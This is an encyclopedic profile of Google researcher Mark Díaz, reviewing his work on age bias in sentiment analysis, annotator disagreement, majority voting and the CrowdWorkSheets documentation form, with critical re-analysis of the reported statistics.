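# Mark Díaz: research career from Northwestern University to Google

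## Education, posts and collaborators

Mark Díaz is a research scientist at Google who studies the people who label data for AI systems and how their backgrounds and experience affect their labels. He trained in human-computer interaction at Northwestern University, where he completed a doctorate in 2020. Much of his work since then concerns what developers should do when the people labelling the data disagree.

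Labelling matters because many AI systems learn from examples that people have already judged. These people are called annotators, and each judgement, such as "offensive" or "safe", is a label. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to label replies from Google's chatbot model LaMDA against a list of safety objectives. The team then used those labels to train a classifier that detects and removes unsafe replies. The replies it removes therefore depend on what the annotators marked as unsafe, and so, to some degree, on who the annotators were.

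### From five opinions to one label

When five annotators judge whether the comment "Not bad for someone his age" is offensive, three might say no and two might say yes. A developer who takes a majority vote records only "not offensive" in the dataset. That label becomes the ground truth, the answer the developer treats as correct when training or testing a model. A model that marks the comment as offensive is then scored as wrong, although two of the five annotators would agree with it. The dataset omits the individual votes, so nobody who downloads it can tell this comment from one on which all five agreed. If every item had split this way, a model could score 100 per cent while contradicting 40 per cent of the annotators' judgements.

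For some tasks the loss hardly matters. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) contrasts asking whether an image contains a human face with asking whether a text is offensive. An image either contains a face or doesn't, so if one annotator in five misses it, that is probably a mistake, which the vote usefully removes. Judging offensiveness is a subjective task, on which informed people can reasonably disagree. A lone dissenter may have been careless, but may also have recognised an insult the others didn't know.

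The two kinds of task are not clearly separate. Denton and colleagues point out that even labels on medical texts vary with the annotators' backgrounds. They also allow that a developer may want annotators to set their own experience aside, for instance when the dataset has to reflect a platform's written policy. So the case against majority voting depends on what the dataset is for.

Voting can also create errors that no annotator made. In most large datasets, each person labels only a fraction of the items, so different groups judge different sentences. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a case in which the same phrase appears in two sentences, and most annotators of one sentence find it offensive while most annotators of the other do not. The model is then trained on contradictory labels for similar content, even if every annotator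 was consistent.

A developer can avoid some of this by releasing more than the winning label. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, set out four levels of detail, which the five-annotator example makes concrete:

- The majority label alone: "not offensive".
- The split: 60 per cent "not offensive", 40 per cent "offensive".
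- Annotator-level labels, a record of what each person said under an anonymous identifier. With these a researcher could check whether the same two people dissent together on hundreds of other comments.
- Annotator-level labels plus facts about the annotators, which might reveal that both dissenters are over sixty.

Only the last level lets anyone test directly whether voting sidelines a particular social group. It also carries the greatest privacy risk, because it links personal details to a person's judgements on sensitive material. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend it only where a developer can share the information responsibly.

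Díaz came to these questions through sentiment analysis, which uses software to score text as positive, neutral or negative. Whether a sentence sounds negative is a subjective judgement. While at Northwestern, he tested such software for age bias in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018).

### Stanford, Chicago and the doctorate

There is little evidence about Díaz's years before Northwestern. The page *Mark Díaz* on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists a bachelor's degree in Science, Technology and Society from Stanford University and two earlier jobs, as a virtual reality research programmer at Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab and as a data manager and analyst at OTV. It gives no dates for the degree or the jobs. Díaz's profiles at Google and at the Social Science Research Council, an American research funder,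 begin with his doctorate and do not mention Stanford or the two jobs.

The OTV entry has some indirect support. The initials fit Open Television, a Chicago platform for independent web series that the Northwestern scholar Aymar Jean Christian founded. Critical Race Digital Studies, a scholars' network, lists a 2020 article, *Platforming Intersectionality*, by Christian, Faithe Day, Díaz and Chelsea Peterson-Salahuddin. If that is the right OTV, Díaz may well have held the job during his student years in Chicago rather than before them. The Stanford entries are plausible for someone who went into human-computer interaction, but The Org is the only source for them.

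According to his Google Research staff profile, Díaz has a PhD in Technology and Social Behavior, a joint programme in computer science and communication, and his adviser was Darren Gergle. Gergle also co-wrote the 2018 age-bias paper, as did Isaac Johnson and Anne Marie Piper of Northwestern and Amanda Lazar of the University of Maryland. Díaz's thesis, *Biases as Values: Evaluating Algorithms in Context*, dates from 2020.

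During his doctorate, Díaz held a graduate fellowship at the Smart Chicago Collaborative, a nonprofit that worked on access to technology in the city. Its notice, *Smart Chicago Welcomes Graduate Fellow Mark Díaz*, describes him as a doctoral student with a background in user experience design who had recently turned to data science as a tool for social problems. It assigns him to data work in support of journalism and advocacy. Google Research describes the fellowship as research into what Black and low-income Chicago residents thought of the city's technology policy. Both accounts can be true, but the later Google description is probably the better guide to what he ended up doing, because Smart Chicago published its notice on the day he arrived. The Google description also fits the papers on civic technology that he published in 2018 and 2019.

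### Teams at Google

Díaz joined Google in 2020 or 2021. The Social Science Research Council writes in its profile *Mark Díaz* that he joined after his doctorate, so no earlier than 2020. Both papers he wrote with Prabhakaran and Davani in October 2021 list Google Research as his affiliation.

Díaz's early team at Google was Ethical Artificial Intelligence. The Social Science Research Council lists him there in a profile that also mentions a role he held in 2022, and describes his research at the time as tracing where social bias in datasets comes from and how it affects the performance of algorithms. By spring 2023 he belonged to the Technology, AI, Society and Culture team (TASC), which Wilcox (2023) introduced in *Responsible AI at Google Research*. Wilcox thanked him among its members, along with his co-authors Denton, Davani and Prabhakaran. The presence of so many co-authors might suggest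 that Google had renamed or merged teams, but Wilcox does not discuss the group's history, and Díaz may simply have transferred.

TASC includes computer scientists, social scientists and people from fields such as digital media and urban science. The team says its work includes methods for documenting how annotators labelled a dataset and for handling their disagreements, which is close to Díaz's own research. In early 2023 the wider organisation was called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Vice-president Marian Croak named it as her unit when she signed Croak (2023), *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*.

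Google Research lists him as a research scientist in TASC, within Responsible AI, on an undated profile that includes a paper from a 2026 conference. The Org gives him the higher title of senior research scientist. Google is the better authority on its own staff, though staff pages can go out of date. The Org places him in New York, and *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) also lists that city as his workplace.

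According to his Google staff profile, Díaz has most recently turned to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a system, often because of how it speaks or writes. This work dates back to at least October and November 2023, when the team held focus groups for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025).

Google also employs Fernando Diaz, who works on search engines and music recommendation and joined the company after posts at Microsoft Research Montréal and Spotify, according to Google Research's profile *Fernando Diaz*. Wilcox thanks both men in the same list. Many databases drop the accent from "Díaz", so readers need a first name to tell which researcher a citation to "Diaz" at Google refers to.

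### Collaborators

Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, a Google researcher in natural language processing, is Díaz's most frequent co-author. He worked on both October 2021 papers about majority voting, *Whose Ground Truth?*, *CrowdWorkSheets* and LaMDA. His interest in annotator disagreement predates their work together. In 2012, he and other colleagues tried penalising a model more heavily for errors on items where the annotators were unanimous.

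Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, who usually appears as Aida Davani, was at the University of Southern California when the 2021 papers came out, and worked on the dataset paper while at Google Research. By 2023 she belonged to TASC. She was first author of *Dealing with Disagreements*, which trains a model to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority label. The pair of papers used data that she and Díaz had each helped build. Davani had co-created a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, and Díaz contributed the sentiment labels from his age-bias research, which already recorded who the annotators were.

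Díaz worked with Remi Denton, credited as Emily Denton in the 2021 and 2022 papers, on the ethics of hiring annotators and on how to document their work. *Whose Ground Truth?* lists its five authors alphabetically and credits them equally, so Denton's first position does not indicate lead authorship. Two of the five, Ian Kivlichan and Rachel Rosen, came from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The group then added Dylan Baker and Razvan Amironesei and expanded that paper, a short survey, into *CrowdWorkSheets*, a set of questions for developers to answer about their annotators, with Díaz as first author.

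Lora Aroyo had argued for years, with Chris Welty, that there is no one true answer in crowdsourced labelling and that disagreement carries information. Díaz's papers cite that work repeatedly. Aroyo and Díaz, both at Google, were co-authors on the LaMDA paper in 2022. In 2023 Aroyo led DICES, which Díaz co-authored. It is a dataset of safety ratings, in which annotators judge whether a chatbot's output is harmful, biased or otherwise unsafe. Díaz has worked on his recent research into humanlike AI with Renee Shelby and Eric Corbett, both of TASC, and Andrew Smart.

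### LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2

Díaz is also listed as an author on papers for some of Google's large language models. *LaMDA* lists him forty-first of sixty authors, between Prabhakaran and Ben Hutchinson. The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Mark Diaz*, also credits him with the papers for PaLM and PaLM 2, two later models. Google's profile of him includes the LaMDA paper but not the other two.

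A place on such an author list is good evidence that he contributed something the project's leaders thought worth crediting, but it doesn't show what he did or that he designed or trained the model. The obvious guess for LaMDA is that he helped with safety annotation. The project needed a demographically diverse group of annotators to judge the safety of replies, he specialized in how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, and two of his co-authors, Prabhakaran and Aroyo, shared that interest. But annotators also judged whether replies were sensible, interesting and factually grounded, and he could have advised on any of that. The bibliography entries for PaLM and PaLM 2 are even weaker evidence of what he did.

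These papers make it hard to measure his influence by counting papers or citations. CSAuthors lists at least 34 papers between 2017 and 2025, but it counts a sixty-author model report the same as a study he led. A citation total would be a worse measure, since papers about a company's flagship models attract attention for reasons that have little to do with any one author in the middle of the list. His first-author papers and the small-team papers on annotation are a much better guide to his own research.

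### Work outside Google

Díaz served as an external evaluator for the 2022 Just Tech Fellowship, a programme of the Social Science Research Council for people working on technology and social justice.

He also spoke on a panel about ageism in AI while on the Ethical AI team. The other panellists were Clara Berridge, who studies the surveillance of older adults and care workers at the University of Washington; Robin Brewer of the University of Michigan, who designs conversational technology for older people and was then also a visiting researcher at Google; and a policy director from AARP, the American organisation for people aged 50 and over. The panel discussed age discrimination in hiring, monitoring in care homes, the scarcity of older annotators, and sentiment software that scores sentences about older people more negatively than those about the young. Díaz had worked on this last subject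 as a doctoral student.

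## Northwestern research: community studies and a test of sentiment software

Díaz was second author of a 2017 study of how older bloggers discuss age discrimination. A year later, he used sentences from the same blogging community to test whether sentiment software scores "old" and "young" differently.

### Older bloggers on ageism

Researchers in human-computer interaction had long treated old age mainly as a problem for technology to fix. Typical projects included disease screening, memory aids and systems that let relatives monitor an older person remotely. Lazar, Brewer and Knowles describe in *HCI and Older Adults* how critics in the early 2010s attacked the field for portraying older people as all alike, in decline and bad with technology. In a 2013 review, for example, Durick and colleagues called it a myth that older people can't learn mainstream technologies, and argued that they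 can but may not need them.

Robin Brewer and Anne Marie Piper published a study of older bloggers in 2016. *Going Gray, Failure to Hire, and the Ick Factor*, by Lazar, Diaz and colleagues (2017), analysed older bloggers' discussions of age discrimination in the United States and Britain. *Golden Years, Golden Shores* (2017), a study of older people in online travel communities, cites the paper as evidence that bloggers aged 50 and over use their posts to work out their own identity and to fight ageist stereotypes.

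The bloggers presented ageing as a positive and natural part of life, and they changed the meaning of some words to do it. "Gray" often has negative overtones when applied to people, but the bloggers used the slogan "Go gray!" to encourage people to let their hair change colour. Díaz and his co-authors later described this as part of a social movement against ageism. Sentiment software trained on older text cannot detect the new meaning.

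Close reading of this kind can show which arguments people make and how they use particular words, but not how common those views are. People who keep a blog and write about ageism are comfortable online and already care about the subject, so they are a poor guide to older people in general. According to *'Age Brings Experience'* (2026), a study of the British website Gransnet, researchers have still paid limited attention to how online communities challenge ageism.

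### Walkability and civic technology

Díaz wrote *Whose Walkability?* (2019) with Nicholas Diakopoulos, who had earlier written a guide for journalists on investigating opaque algorithms. Its subtitle is "challenges in algorithmically measuring subjective experience". Walkability is how well a neighbourhood suits people on foot. An algorithm can count the shops within a mile, but whether a street feels pleasant or safe depends on who is walking down it. A single walkability score, like a single sentiment label, therefore raises the question of whose judgement it represents. Díaz showed the same interest in residents' own views in papers on civic technology in Chicago.

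*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, cites both *Whose Walkability?* and the age-bias paper. The age-bias paper is a clear example of an audit, in which a researcher changes a system's input and records how the output changes.

### Fifteen tools and one changed word

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* won a Best Paper award at CHI 2018, a leading conference in human-computer interaction. Díaz and colleagues worried that biased software would mislead the companies and political campaigns that use sentiment scores to gauge opinion. If the software gives a lower score to any text that mentions old people, opinion of programmes such as Medicare, the American public health insurance that mainly serves people over 65, will appear more hostile than it is.

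The team collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments written in the blogging community between 2004 and 2016. They randomly sampled 162 sentences containing "old". They dropped sentences in which the word described a thing ("old movie") or gave someone's exact age, along with complicated sentences and any that already mentioned youth. That left 121, such as "Old age is worth waiting for." They made a copy of each with "young" in place of "old" and ran all 242 sentences through 15 sentiment tools, which rated each as negative, neutral or positive.

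The two sentences in a pair differ by one word, so any difference in score must come from that word. "This old guy was 3 or 4 feet from the tide line" scored less positively than the same sentence about a young guy, although neither expresses an opinion. Some swaps produce odd English ("Young age is worth waiting for"), but the team found similar results with 558 sentences they had written themselves.

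Overall, "young" sentences were 66 per cent more likely than "old" ones to score positive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 111 per cent. Negative scores did not differ significantly. The bias therefore consisted mostly of tools giving "old" sentences fewer positive scores, rather than more negative ones.

The team's regression compares positive scores with neutral ones, so the 66 per cent figure refers to the ratio of positive to neutral scores. If a tool rated 20 "old" sentences positive and 80 neutral, a 66 per cent higher ratio would mean about 29 positive and 71 neutral for the "young" versions.

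The 66 per cent figure also doesn't apply equally to all 15 tools. Nine use a lexicon, a list of words with preset sentiment values, which the tool combines to score a sentence. The other six learn at least partly from labelled examples. The regression includes a separate term for how the age effect differs between these types. Read in the standard way, the 66 per cent therefore applies only to the five lexicon tools whose makers had checked them on material other than social media. For tools that learn from examples, the regression implies a ratio of about 0.98 (1.66 × 0.59), or almost no difference between "old" and "young". Díaz and colleagues report that the effect was weaker in these tools, but they present 66 per cent as the result across all 15.

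Separate regressions for each tool fit this narrower reading. Only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to score "young" sentences positive, three of them lexicon-based, and one was significantly more likely to score them negative. With 121 pairs per tool, the test could easily miss a small bias, so tools without a significant result may still be biased. But the variation between tools is a good reason not to apply the headline figure to sentiment software in general.

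Testing more sentences adds little for a lexicon tool. If its word list gives "young" a higher value than "old", that difference affects every pair of sentences that swaps one word for the other, and anyone could find it by looking up the two words.

The paper's introduction also claims that tools validated on social media show more age bias, but the regression doesn't support this. Those tools gave fewer positive scores overall, and their gap between "old" and "young" did not differ significantly from the gap in other tools.

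In 2019 Díaz and colleagues published a five-page version at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in a track for award-winning papers from elsewhere. It includes the 66 per cent figure from the combined regression but omits the results for individual tools, only four of which showed the effect on their own.

### Adjectives that imply age

Writers can also hint at age without naming it. To find words that do this, the team used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. A program learns the numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors can then show relationships between words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Embeddings also reflect stereotypes. In a 2016 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "computer programmer"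 minus "man" plus "woman" gave "homemaker".

Díaz and colleagues did the same with age. In one set of embeddings they got:

- "stubborn" − "young" + "old" = "obstinate"
- "stubborn" − "old" + "young" = "courageous"

As a control, they used the word closest in meaning to the original, which for "stubborn" was also "obstinate". They repeated this for 500 common adjectives in ten sets of embeddings, which were trained on Wikipedia and news articles, on web pages or on tweets. They then put the adjectives into three templates, such as "The [adjective] [noun] wrote an amazing novel", using "man", "woman" and "person" as nouns. This produced 135,000 sentences, and they scored each one with 15 tools, for a total of 2,025,000 scores.

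The effects were much smaller than in the swap test. Sentences with "older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely to score positive as the controls, and sentences with "younger" adjectives 1.09 times as likely, which makes the "younger" sentences about 20 per cent more likely to score positive than the "older" ones. With two million scores, even tiny differences are statistically significant, including a 3 per cent increase in negative scores for "older" adjectives. But the pattern was more widespread than in the swap test, with 12 of the 15 tools significantly less likely to give "older" adjectives a positive score.

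A tool that scores "the courageous man" higher than "the obstinate man" has scored them correctly, because only "courageous" is a compliment. These results therefore don't show that the tools made mistakes. The bias comes from the embeddings, in which a shift towards youth turns "stubborn" into "courageous". The experiment is better evidence about embeddings than about sentiment tools, and it matters most for software built on embeddings.

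Embeddings trained on tweets showed the most bias, and those trained on Wikipedia and news showed the least. The embeddings also differed in how many numbers they used to represent each word, so Díaz and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the source text.

### Removing "old" and "young" from the training data

The team then tried to reduce the bias in a classifier of their own. They used the training data behind Sentiment140, one of the 15 tools. The data contains more than a million tweets, which a program had labelled positive or negative based on their emoticons.

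A filter for "old" and "young" picked out 13,781 tweets. The team trained the same kind of model on all the tweets, on those 13,781 alone, and on the rest. They tested each version on 169 pairs of blog sentences and recorded the probability it gave to "positive".

| Training data | Mean for "old" sentences | Mean for "young" sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.5196 | 0.5867 | 0.0671 |
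| Only tweets with "old" or "young" | 0.4492 | 0.5161 | 0.0669 |
| All tweets except those | 0.5608 | 0.5671 | 0.0063 |

With all the tweets, the model classified 23 more "young" sentences than "old" ones as positive. Leaving out the "old" and "young" tweets cut the difference to two, which was not statistically significant.

This looks like a successful repair, but the type of model makes the result close to inevitable. The team used a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. During training it learns a weight for each word, and to score a sentence it adds up the weights:

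log-odds of "positive" = starting value + sum of the word weights

The model then converts the log-odds into a probability. The sentences in a pair differ by one word, so their log-odds can differ only by the weight of "young" minus the weight of "old". If neither word appears in the training data, the model has no weight for either and skips both. The two sentences then become the same list of words and must get the same probability, whatever the remaining tweets contain. Deleting "old" and "young" from the test sentences would have the same effect without retraining.

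By that reasoning the gap should have been exactly zero, but it was 0.0063, most likely because tweets with "older", "younger" and similar forms stayed in the training data. The test sentences include such forms, and the paper does not specify whether the filter covered them.

The same problem affects the team's conclusions about the source of the bias. They considered whether it might come from unrelated tweets or from a shortage of tweets about age. Neither could make a bag-of-words model score two words differently when both are missing from its training data. The experiment does show that, in this dataset, "old" was more associated with negative emoticons than "young" was. Many of those tweets were presumably about old phones or old songs, but the team got similar results from a smaller set of 1,550 tweets with phrases such as "older people".

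The main limit of the fix, as Díaz and colleagues acknowledge, is that it addresses explicit age bias but not implicit bias, such as coded language and stereotyping. For example, a filter for "old" and "young" would miss the title of a later study of stories by language models, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), because it contains neither word. The team also warned that the method might not work for models that take account of word order.

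A drawback is that a model trained without "old" can't learn anything from the word, even when a blogger uses it with pride.

### The thesis and its older annotators

Díaz's 2020 thesis, *Biases as Values*, continued the 2018 project. Google Research describes his doctoral work as being about age-related biases in sentiment analysis. He and his co-authors had already argued that researchers should treat a sentiment score as an estimate of how the people behind the training data would judge a text. For a model trained on Twitter, those people are mostly young. On this view, a model's bias reflects somebody's values, and a developer has to ask whether those values suit the people the model will be used on. The thesis's title suggests that it developed this argument.

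One practical response is to have older people label the data. The 2018 paper proposed this as future work but cautioned that their labels might also contain age bias, because older people absorb ageist messages too. According to *craft session recap*, the written summary of the ageism panel, annotators over 35 are rare because of low pay, a lack of benefits and difficult working conditions, and older people with disabilities often struggle to use the annotation platforms.

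Díaz nevertheless recruited a large group. In 2020 he published the Older Adult Annotator Demographic and Attitudinal Survey on Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive. The survey covered a nationally representative sample of people aged 50 to over 90. They answered questions about their experiences of ageism and whether they thought technology was ageist. They also completed the Aging Anxiety Scale, a 1993 questionnaire that covers fear of old people, worries about appearance and fear of loss.

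The sentiment dataset from this research contains 14,071 texts and 59,240 labels from 1,481 annotators, according to Prabhakaran and colleagues. That is an average of 40 labels per person and about four per text. Annotators used a five-point scale from −2 (most negative) to +2 (most positive). *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reproduces one text about a hotel bar that served "fresh avocados, old chicken, and reasonably recent greens". Two annotators rated it +2, one 0 and one −1.

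The annotators were all older adults, so their labels can show how older people differ from one another. Finding out whether older people judge sentiment differently from younger people would require a younger group to label the same texts.

Prabhakaran and colleagues credit the dataset to the 2018 paper, as does *You Are What You Annotate*, but this is almost certainly wrong. The 2018 experiments used labels from emoticons, and the paper doesn't describe collecting labels from older people. The thesis is a much better fit because the survey dates from the same year, its title refers to annotators, and 1,483 people completed both of its questionnaires, only two more than annotated the sentiment dataset.

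## Google research on annotators: re-analysed datasets and documentation

At Google, Díaz returned to the older adults' sentiment labels with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Aida Mostafazadeh Davani to study how well a majority vote represents the annotators who voted. They used labels from earlier projects, so they didn't need to recruit annotators but could study only what those projects had recorded.

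### How closely annotators match the majority

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same items. Besides the sentiment texts, they used posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech, and Reddit comments, which 82 people had labelled for emotions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

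kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If an annotator and the majority each call half of the texts positive, they would match on 50 per cent by chance. Matching on 70 per cent therefore gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In the sentiment dataset, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators, or about a third, rarely agreed with the majority. For disgust, 27 of the 82 emotion annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. How well a majority vote represents individual annotators can therefore vary a lot between emotions, even with the same annotators and comments.

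A low kappa may reflect carelessness, chance or a different view of the texts. With only about 40 labels per sentiment annotator, measured kappas would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.14 even if every annotator's true kappa were 0.4. The figure of 450 therefore probably overstates how many annotators consistently saw the texts differently from the majority.

The team also compared social groups in the sentiment dataset. Average agreement was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and by politics were not significant.

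The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. With evenly balanced labels, the gap amounts to about one of the 40 texts each person labelled.

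There is also a problem with the team's test for racial differences, reported as F(2, 2387) = 3.77. The second number in the brackets is the number of observations minus the number of groups, so three racial groups imply 2,390 observations. But the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, and the team had already excluded groups with fewer than 50 members.

Prabhakaran and colleagues don't explain the difference. The analysis may have counted some people more than once, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. With the same averages and spreads but only 1,481 observations, F would fall to about 2.3 and its p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.10. The team also ran three such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.017.

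The racial difference is therefore weak evidence that voting sidelines Black annotators. The team had to leave out the smallest groups, such as the two Middle Eastern annotators and the one non-binary annotator, so the study has no findings on them. But the recommendation to release annotator-level labels doesn't depend on the racial difference, because any better test would need those labels.

### A separate output for each annotator

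Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model that uses annotator-level labels directly. It works in four steps:

1. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts each post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each annotator has a separate output layer, which uses those numbers to predict that person's label.
3. During training, each output learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, but everybody's labels help to adjust the shared BERT model.
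4. For a new post, every output makes a prediction, and the majority of those predictions becomes the final label.

The vote still takes place, but it comes last, so a developer can look at the split or apply a different rule.

The team compared this model with a standard one trained on the majority label. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really were hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the averages for the Gab posts:

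| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the majority label | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 |
| One output per annotator | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 |

For every 100 hateful posts, the standard model caught about 69 and wrongly flagged about 70 others. The multi-annotator model caught 60 and wrongly flagged about 42. A platform that cares most about catching hate speech might well prefer the standard model, despite its lower F1. A stricter threshold for flagging posts would reduce the standard model's false alarms, but the team does not report how the two models would then compare.

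When the team trained 18 separate models instead of sharing BERT between annotators, F1 fell to 53.54 and training time rose from 22 to 158 minutes, because each model learned from only one person's labels.

The team calculated these F1 scores against the majority label, so a model doesn't score higher for representing a minority view. They also measured how well the outputs predicted each annotator's own labels, with an F1 of 63.20, but reported no score for the standard model on that task.

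Results on the emotion data were weaker. With all 82 annotators, the new model scored higher than the other on joy and sadness but lower on the remaining four emotions. Many annotators had labelled too few examples to train the model's outputs for them, and some had no positive examples of a given emotion. When the team kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the new model scored higher on four of the six emotions, each time by less than one point. Both models averaged about 45.3 across all six.

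The more useful result may be the model's estimate of disagreement. The team measured disagreement on a yes-or-no label with this formula:

disagreement = (yes-votes × no-votes) / (total votes)²

A 3–2 split gives (3 × 2) / 5² = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for an even split. A unanimous vote gives (5 × 0) / 5² = 0.

The same formula works on the 18 predicted votes for a new post. On Gab, the average score was 0.049 when the model's final label was correct, about what a 17–1 split gives, and 0.170 when it was wrong, close to a 14–4 split. A platform could therefore send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator. For example, every annotator who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" marked it as hate speech, but only 8 of the model's 18 outputs did, so its final label was wrong. That split gives a score of 0.247, which would have sent the post for review. However, a moderator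 would not see the wrong predictions that were nearly unanimous.

Predicted disagreement followed the annotators' real disagreement more closely than two common measures of a model's confidence did. But a simpler model that the team trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well. To decide which posts need review, a developer may therefore need only the split of votes on each post, which carries less privacy risk than a record of each person's labels.

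### Grouping annotators, and the wider case against voting

A separate output for each annotator is practical with 18 or 82 annotators, but the sentiment dataset would need 1,481 outputs. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one output.

In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), Belay, Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on hate speech, sentiment and emotion data, mostly in African languages. They calculated the agreement between each pair of annotators on texts both had labelled, then used it to cluster the annotators into groups, usually three. Each group voted on its own label, and the model learned to predict each group's label separately before a final vote.

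Fifteen of their datasets had enough annotators for grouping to make a difference. With a shared language model, one output per group beat one output per annotator on 11 of the 15, and the median gain across all 15 was two points. This is decent evidence that grouping annotators saves computation without losing accuracy.

The gains over majority voting are less convincing, because some of the majority-vote models performed poorly. Belay and colleagues score models by macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label. On the Gab data, their majority-vote model scored 47.4. Always answering "not hate" would score about 47.5, because only 9 per cent of the posts are hateful. Their majority-vote models for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese also scored almost exactly what always giving the same answer would.

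These models had probably failed to learn the task, which makes any alternative look good. The standard model from 2021 would score roughly 76 on the same measure for Gab, higher than the 73.6 Belay and colleagues report for their best grouped model. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different language models and test procedures.

Grouping annotators would also be difficult for the sentiment dataset that prompted the suggestion. Annotators labelled about 40 texts each, and each text received four labels, so an average annotator shares a text with at most 9 per cent of the others. The method cannot score agreement for the remaining pairs, and Belay and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

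Criticism of majority voting had spread well beyond Díaz's circle by 2026. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap* and called the practice "a primary site of demographic discrimination". In one experiment they cite, changing the demographic mix of a simulated jury of annotators altered 14 per cent of decisions about toxic comments, a meaningful share. The review sorts papers by theme and doesn't combine their measurements, so it can't establish how large the effect usually is. The small racial gap in the sentiment data is a reason to doubt that voting discriminates this strongly in every dataset.

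### From recommendations to a form

*Whose Ground Truth?* and *CrowdWorkSheets* focus on the decisions developers make while collecting labels, because better models can't recover information that a developer never recorded.

Denton and colleagues treat experience as a kind of expertise. They cite research on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Annotators with ties to the community knew local language that outsiders could miss. Expertise can also lead annotators to make mistakes. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

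Working conditions affect labels too. In a survey that both papers cite, 94 per cent of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. That risk gives annotators good reason to guess what the client wants instead of giving their honest opinion. A dataset can then show high agreement because everyone made the same guess.

Denton and colleagues ended with recommendations. *CrowdWorkSheets* turned them into a form with 25 questions in five stages, and illustrated it with an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets that annotators label for toxicity:

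| Stage | Sample question | Answer for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Task formulation | What does the developer assume about annotators? | They know enough English and social media to interpret the tweets |
| Selecting annotators | Should some perspectives have priority? | Yes, those of people who have experienced online harassment |
| Platform and infrastructure | How much did annotators earn? | $6.25 for 40 tweets, designed to take 15 minutes, or $25 an hour |
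| Analysis and evaluation | Did the developer look for patterns in disagreement? | Agreement was low overall but high within many demographic groups |
| Release and maintenance | Can annotators withdraw their labels later? | No, because the developer can't link people to their answers |

In their answers, the imaginary developers say they had to limit the number of tweets to pay annotators fairly. At $6.25 per batch, five labels for each tweet would cost more than $15,000. The developers also reject annotators who fail to mark certain tweets as toxic, so their own judgement limits how much disagreement they accept.

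The last answer in the table conflicts with Díaz's other work. The invented dataset includes every label along with the annotator's demographic group, but its developers can't tell which labels came from the same person. Nobody could train the multi-annotator model on it, because training requires each person's labels to be grouped together. A real developer might reasonably make this choice to protect annotators' privacy, but it gives up much of what Díaz and his co-authors wanted to preserve in their 2021 papers.

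Díaz and colleagues invented the case, so it shows how to fill in the form but doesn't test whether doing so improves a dataset. A test might give the form to some teams and not others, then compare the labels, the annotators' pay or the mistakes later users make.

### Who uses the form

Some developers have used it. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for finding bias in computer vision, answers the questions in an appendix. It explains that the developers relaxed the English requirement for people judging skin tone, and translated the instructions for that task into Spanish, to get a more diverse group of annotators.

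Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, also include a full response to the *CrowdWorkSheets* form, for a study in which 18 volunteers labelled video. They call the form "widely employed" but cite only *FACET* as an example. They combined six people's labels for each video by majority vote. This is consistent with *CrowdWorkSheets*, which includes a request to explain how labels are combined but leaves the method to developers.

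Two documented cases show that the form is usable but give little evidence of how common it is. Munir and colleagues list it among frameworks that developers often adopt for appearances, without disclosing much about social harm or uncertainty. They criticise documentation frameworks in general and didn't examine completed copies of this one.

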